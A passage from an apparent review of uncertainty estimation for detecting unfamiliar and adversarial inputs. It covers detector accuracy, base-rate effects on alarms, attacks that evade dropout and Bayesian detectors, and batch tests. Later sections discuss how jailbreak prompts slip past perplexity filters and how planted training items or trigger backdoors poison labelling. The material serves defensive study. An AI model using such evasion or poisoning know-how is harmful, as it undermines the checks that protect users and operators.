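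The face data independently support that last finding. The near foreign set there consisted of drawings, dolls and animals that a face-finding program had mistaken for people. The fourteen methods detected them with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.675, whereas a logistic regression trained on the same features with the correct labels reached 0.98. Some of that difference came from the style of the source rather than the content of the images, since the regression could also distinguish the original faces from real faces in that source, with an AUROC of 0.94. But the features still held information that the methods didn't use.

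One remedy is to train with foreign examples, as Burghoff and colleagues did for road obstacles. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a collection of other images, it detected most foreign sets better, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The network also became more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar objects. Adding a class for "anything else" had a similar limit. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, flagged bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. These results fit the density ratio, because foreign examples supply its missing half only for the kinds of input they represent.

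Li and colleagues also question whether detection is the right aim. A hospital that changes its camera usually wants correct diagnoses from the new photographs, not an alarm on each one. In one of their language experiments, the researchers trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. With 5% false alarms permitted, the detectors missed over 95% of these pairs, which is no better than guessing. But the task in SNLI is the same, with the same three possible answers, so the missed detections do no harm if the model answers correctly.

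Their argument shows that an unfamiliar input can get a low score, but a high score can still help flag one. In Paplhám and colleagues' comparison, a deep ensemble of five networks trained on 45,000 images detected foreign images with an AUROC of 0.902 when they were similar to the training images and 0.929 when they were less similar. Whether that is good enough depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how people respond to the alarms.

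### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 in 10,000 photographs is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the scores of familiar and anomalous photographs follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, better than any method in the comparison. Out of a million photographs:

| | Photographs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | 95 |
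| Ordinary | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms (about 0.2%) are real, so a person would have to check roughly 527 flagged photographs for each anomaly found. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% without lowering the detection rate. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares familiar and unfamiliar inputs in pairs, so it does not depend on how rare the unfamiliar ones are.

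The same detector is much more useful when anomalies are common. The share of its alarms that are real rises from 16% when 1 input in 100 is anomalous to 95% when half are. An operator can also watch the number of alarms instead of investigating each one. Out of 1,000 ordinary photographs, the detector flags about 50, give or take about 7 by chance. If a new camera starts supplying a tenth of the photographs, the number rises to about 140. Even a detector that caught only 40% of the new camera's photographs would raise about 85 alarms, five standard deviations above normal. This is the best argument for keeping imperfect detectors, since one check of the equipment can replace dozens of checks on individual patients. Counting alarms does not help with single rare cases or with changes that don't affect the scores.

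Another reason to keep them is that they need little extra computation. The highest class probability needs none, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it remains competitive with more elaborate scores. Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, add a small network to an already trained classifier without changing its predictions or collecting more data. For each class $c$, the small network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$. The proportions of these numbers give the class probabilities, and their total indicates how much evidence supports those probabilities. Values of 50 and 50 give the same 50/50 prediction as 1 and 1, but the first pair indicates strong evidence that the input is ambiguous, while the second indicates almost no evidence about the input.

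The added network takes input from several layers of the classifier, because a foreign input that matches the training data in one layer is unlikely to match in all of them. This might help with the dogs whose final features overlapped with those of cats. Shen and colleagues decide when to stop training by adding noise to ordinary images and treating the results as foreign. This method needs no real foreign examples, but a stopping point that works for noisy images may not work for a new kind of object.

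In medicine, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning System* (2021) describes a similar use of uncertainty to warn staff. The laboratory trained networks to diagnose a heart condition from electrocardiograms and to predict shock in trauma patients from vital signs and injury patterns. It reports that ranking patients by uncertainty identified the difficult and ambiguous cases. The announcement gives no error rates and doesn't describe what doctors did with the flagged cases, so it doesn't show that patients received better care. An ambiguous electrocardiogram may also closely resemble the network's training data. Sending it to a cardiologist is selective prediction, which requires a good estimate of the chance of error. An electrocardiogram recorded with misplaced electrodes requires a detector for unfamiliar inputs, because the network might misread it with full confidence.

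## Flagging inputs made to deceive

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. With images, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. An altered retinal image can look unchanged to a doctor, but the network gives the wrong diagnosis, usually with a high probability. Because the class probability doesn't reveal the problem, researchers have tried using epistemic uncertainty to detect these inputs.

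The reasoning is that natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and training constrains a network's output only in and near that part. If an alteration pushes a photograph outside it, models that agree on natural photographs may disagree on the altered one, and their disagreement would reveal the change. An early study, *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017), found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about altered images, much as they were about images with random noise, which is consistent with this reasoning.

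### Entropy against mutual information

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) asked which measure of uncertainty is best for detecting inputs made to deceive. They first blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels of a 1 and a 7 gives two faint, overlapping digits, unlike anything in the training set. Blending the compressed versions of the digits inside a network trained to compress and redraw them gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, while mutual information was high mainly for the pixel averages. A detector based on entropy would therefore raise false alarms over ambiguous handwriting.

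Their main test used photographs of cats and dogs, a pretrained network and 20 dropout passes. They altered photographs with three standard attacks, each at two strengths, and measured how well each score separated the results from ordinary photographs, some of which had random noise added. They reported AUROCs rather than detection rates at a fixed threshold.

| Attack and strength | Entropy | Mutual information | Attacks that changed the label |
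|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, 5 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| Basic iterative, 10 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Momentum iterative, 5 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| Momentum iterative, 10 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |
| Fast gradient, 5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Fast gradient, 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |

Mutual information was only slightly better than guessing at detecting altered photographs. If its scores for altered and ordinary photographs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.73 means catching about 22% of the altered ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Entropy did far worse than guessing against the two stronger attacks, because the network was usually more confident about an altered photograph than about an ordinary one.

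Two dropout passes are enough to show how the measures can disagree so sharply:

| Photograph | Probability of "dog" in each pass | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but ambiguous | 50% and 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| Altered | 99.9% and 90% | 0.29 bits | 0.05 bits |

The ambiguous photograph ranks as more suspicious than the altered one by entropy and less suspicious by mutual information. But mutual information can never exceed entropy, as Smith and Gal point out. If the average prediction for an altered photograph is almost certain, its entropy is close to zero, so its mutual information must be too.

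Smith and Gal also found regions where the dropout network classified meaningless images with confidence and showed little uncertainty. A small ensemble of dropout networks eliminated some of these regions. They concluded that dropout alone is not a convincing defence, but that better approximations of the posterior should make networks harder to fool. They also wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own results the two stronger attacks changed the label more often with dropout active (90–92% of the time) than without it (74–76%).

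### Opponents who know about the detector

Smith and Gal's attacks targeted only the predicted label. An opponent who knows about the detector can look for an altered image that the network misclassifies with low estimated uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already tested ten detectors from seven papers and found that such opponents could evade all ten. Six were significantly less effective than believed even when the opponent did not know about them.

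Dropout uncertainty did best. It detected 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs when an opponent unaware of it used a strong attack. An opponent who knew about it evaded it 98% of the time, but had to make alterations about 1.8 times as large on digits and five times as large on photographs. At that size, the digits began to look suspicious to a person, but the photographs still looked normal. An opponent who knew the method but had no access to the trained network still succeeded on 90% of digits.

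Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, the detector would have seemed fairly robust. A detector may pass a test only because the attack was weak, so the result depends on how hard the testers tried.

They also found evidence that altered images do not always lie far from the training data. One detector estimated how dense the training data was around an image in the network's feature space. For CIFAR-10, the estimated density was higher for the altered photograph than for the original in 80% of cases.

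Smith and Gal hoped that a better posterior would help where dropout had failed. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with several kinds of Bayesian network, including ones sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method for small networks. All of them failed to detect the attacks, even those that targeted only the label and ignored the uncertainty. This is probably because networks sampled from one posterior share their training images and design, so they can make the same errors, as reward models built on one pretrained model do.

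Feng and colleagues also examined earlier claims that Bayesian networks resist such attacks, including Smith and Gal's. They attribute the apparent robustness to experimental errors and report that it disappeared once they fixed them, so even the modest AUROC of 0.73 may be too favourable. They object that Rawat and colleagues used a weak attack and tested on handwritten digits, where defences often work better than on photographs. In the view of Feng and colleagues, after almost a decade of research, only training on adversarial examples has given lasting robustness at the alteration sizes researchers usually test.

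### Corrupting the uncertainty and keeping the answer

An attacker may want to mislead people who rely on the uncertainty estimate without changing the model's answer. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) showed that altered inputs can make correct predictions look less certain and wrong ones more certain while every predicted class stays the same.

A clinic would have trouble noticing that its network's uncertainty estimates had been corrupted. Suppose the network misreads 50 of 1,000 photographs, and a specialist reviews the 100 with the highest uncertainty. Those 100 might include 40 of the mistakes if the estimates are good, but none if they are corrupted. The network's accuracy would be 95% in both cases, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the problem.

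The uncertainty estimate can also fail by being too high for familiar inputs. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) studied a Bayesian network that normally has low entropy on handwritten digits and high entropy on images from a different collection. Small alterations to the digits raised their entropy so much that the network became nearly useless for telling the two collections apart. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of failure, in which networks mostly rejected familiar images. An attacker could use it to flood a clinic with false alarms until the staff stop responding.

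### Recent tests, including batches of images

Uncertainty estimates still respond to attacks that are not designed to evade them. In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), dropout uncertainty on photographs of faces was stable for unaltered images and rose sharply under three standard attacks. The paper recommends using it to flag anomalous inputs after deployment. Carlini and Wagner's dropout detector had also done well against attackers who were unaware of it, so this result is little evidence of how the method would perform against attackers who know about it.

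*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) examined a related signal, whether a prediction stays the same after a mild change to the input, such as smoothing. On clean images and under unfamiliar shifts, the signal was a noisier version of the network's ordinary confidence and took more computation. On images with added noise or adversarial alterations, it carried extra information, because these changes raise confidence in the wrong class and smoothing partly undoes them. The gain grew with the network's overconfidence. The check is therefore most useful when there is already reason to distrust the network's confidence, and it should not replace confidence on ordinary inputs.

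The best recent result against informed opponents comes from testing images in batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a trusted reference set, using features from the classifier. Their first statistic measures how spread out the features are. With a kernel $k$ that equals 1 for identical features, the spread of a set is

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[k(f(x), f(x'))\big],$$

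where $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are the features of two different images from the set. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.4 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and the statistic is their squared difference, 0.04. The second statistic compares how much each image's features vary when the program adds random noise to it.

To decide whether a difference is large enough for an alarm, the program repeatedly shuffles the reference images and the batch together, splits them again at random, and recomputes the score. It sets the threshold so that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed it. This keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% per batch, so a clinic that tested photographs in batches of 50 would get about one false alarm per 1,000 photographs.

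The next table gives the share of batches detected on CIFAR-10 when every image in the batch is adversarial. In each "informed" column, the opponent tried to evade the statistic named there.

| Images per batch | Spread, unaware | Spread, informed | Noise response, unaware | Noise response, informed | Combined, unaware | Combined, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 19% | 49% | 39% | 100% | 82% |
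| 20 | 100% | 33% | 83% | 71% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The spread statistic performed perfectly against an unaware opponent but poorly against an informed one, the same pattern Carlini and Wagner found. The combined test's performance dropped much less. This is encouraging, especially since an older batch test in Carlini and Wagner's experiments failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 photographs.

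But Zhou and colleagues designed both the detector and the attacks on it. It is also odd that the combined test still detected 82% of ten-image batches when informed opponents had reduced detection by its two parts to 19% and 39%. Suppressing both signals at once may be harder, or the search for images that evade the combined score may have been less effective, like Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout. An attack by an independent team would help decide between these explanations.

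The test also needs a fairly high concentration of adversarial images. Against an unaware opponent, it detected 90% of 50-image batches containing 20 adversarial images, but only 35% of those containing 10. The spread statistic alone detected 78% of the batches containing 10, but it was easier for an informed opponent to evade. An opponent who needs the network to misread only one photograph would probably go unnoticed if the rest of the batch were ordinary. An alarm doesn't identify the altered images or prove that there are any, since a harmless change such as a new camera can shift the same statistics.

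### Manipulative prompts

A manipulative prompt tries to get a language model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. The usual score for unusual text is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A string of meaningless characters might average 1 in 5,000, for a perplexity of 5,000, and would be easy to flag.

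Averaging over a long prompt hides a short unusual stretch. With 200 ordinary tokens and 20 meaningless ones at these probabilities, the overall perplexity is only 33. A detector can score short stretches separately, but then each ordinary prompt has more chances to set it off. If each prompt has 20 stretches, and each stretch has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of ordinary prompts will trigger at least one.

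Another problem is that perplexity, like density for images, measures how unusual an input is rather than whether it was made to deceive. Computer code, rare names and misspelled questions can all have high perplexity, while a manipulative request in plain, grammatical English may have low perplexity. Li and colleagues' detectors missed nearly all the sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection, which shows that text from another source can look ordinary to a detector.

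Uncertainty about the model's reply, measured by whether several models disagree about refusing a request, could expose some manipulative prompts. It would also flag legitimate borderline questions, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is dangerous. If a prompt has persuaded all the models to comply, they may agree with one another, and the low uncertainty will let the prompt through. A filter's detection and false-alarm rates depend on the mix of prompts it receives, so the operator has to measure them on its own traffic.

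### Planted items in the labelling loop

Active learning gives an opponent another target, because the uncertainty estimate determines which items people label. Suppose an opponent has planted 500 items in a pool of 100,000, and people can label 500 items in total. Random selection would pick two or three planted items on average. If the planted items have the highest uncertainty scores, selecting the most uncertain items would pick all 500 of them.

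Labeling inputs made to deceive could be a waste. Even though nobody had planted deceptive questions, Karamcheti and colleagues' active learners used much of their early labeling budget on questions that the model could not learn to answer.

An opponent could also steer the model by planting hundreds of items. Even if they were labelled correctly, these items would change the mix of the training data and shift training towards cases the opponent chose. If an alteration can make a wrong prediction look certain, an opponent could also use it to keep an item from reaching a labeller.

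The danger is greater if the opponent also supplies some of the labels. Joysula Rao of IBM explained at a 2018 US National Academies workshop that planted training data can make a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a particular trigger (Casola and Ali, 2019, *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*). Such tampering is hard to detect because the model performs well on standard tests. The best detection methods at the time required trusted training data, which a project that collects data from the public may not have.

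A project is more exposed to deceptive inputs if outsiders can add to its data pool. Anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot, whereas outsiders can hardly insert a fake galaxy into a telescope survey. Melo and colleagues' rule for choosing comparisons could be vulnerable when prompts come from the public, since it can favour nonsensical ones.

Some of the selection rules described earlier should limit the damage. Scoring a batch jointly gives near-copies little additional credit, so an opponent would need many different items. EPIG gives a low score to items unrelated to the inputs the model will be used on, provided those target inputs come from a trusted source and not from the pool. Choosing half of the labels at random limits planted items to little more than half of the labelling budget. These are inferences from how the rules work. The irrelevant images in Bickford Smith and colleagues'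 experiments, for example, did not come from an opponent who knew the rule.

Harikumar and colleagues address a related problem in their July 2026 work on robust Bayesian decisions, where the opponent can change an input of the case to be decided. For each decision $d$, they take the worst outcome $U_d$ over all values $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded value $x$, and then choose

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \min_{|x'-x|\le\epsilon} U_d(x').$$

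If treatment A scores 10 at the recorded cholesterol level but could fall to 2 within the range, while treatment B scores 8 and never falls below 7, the robust choice is B.

On synthetic data, their selection rule changed its preferred decisions less often as labels came in than the version without the worst-case step, but it was less accurate when the inputs were undisturbed. The researchers then used records of knee osteoarthritis patients to choose among five follow-up times, treating body mass index as the input that might be wrong. With a bound of 0.7, their rule gave better average outcomes than the other methods and equal or better worst-case outcomes. With a bound of 20, it did worse than several of them because it guarded against changes too large to be useful. On a synthetic problem with 20 inputs, each selection took 585 seconds, compared with 247 without the worst-case step.

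Even if the user picks the right inputs and a sensible bound, the worst case covers only the new patient's readings. The rule still treats the records in the pool and their outcomes as correct. It can protect a treatment decision against a misleading blood test, but planted patient records could still lead to a wrong decision.
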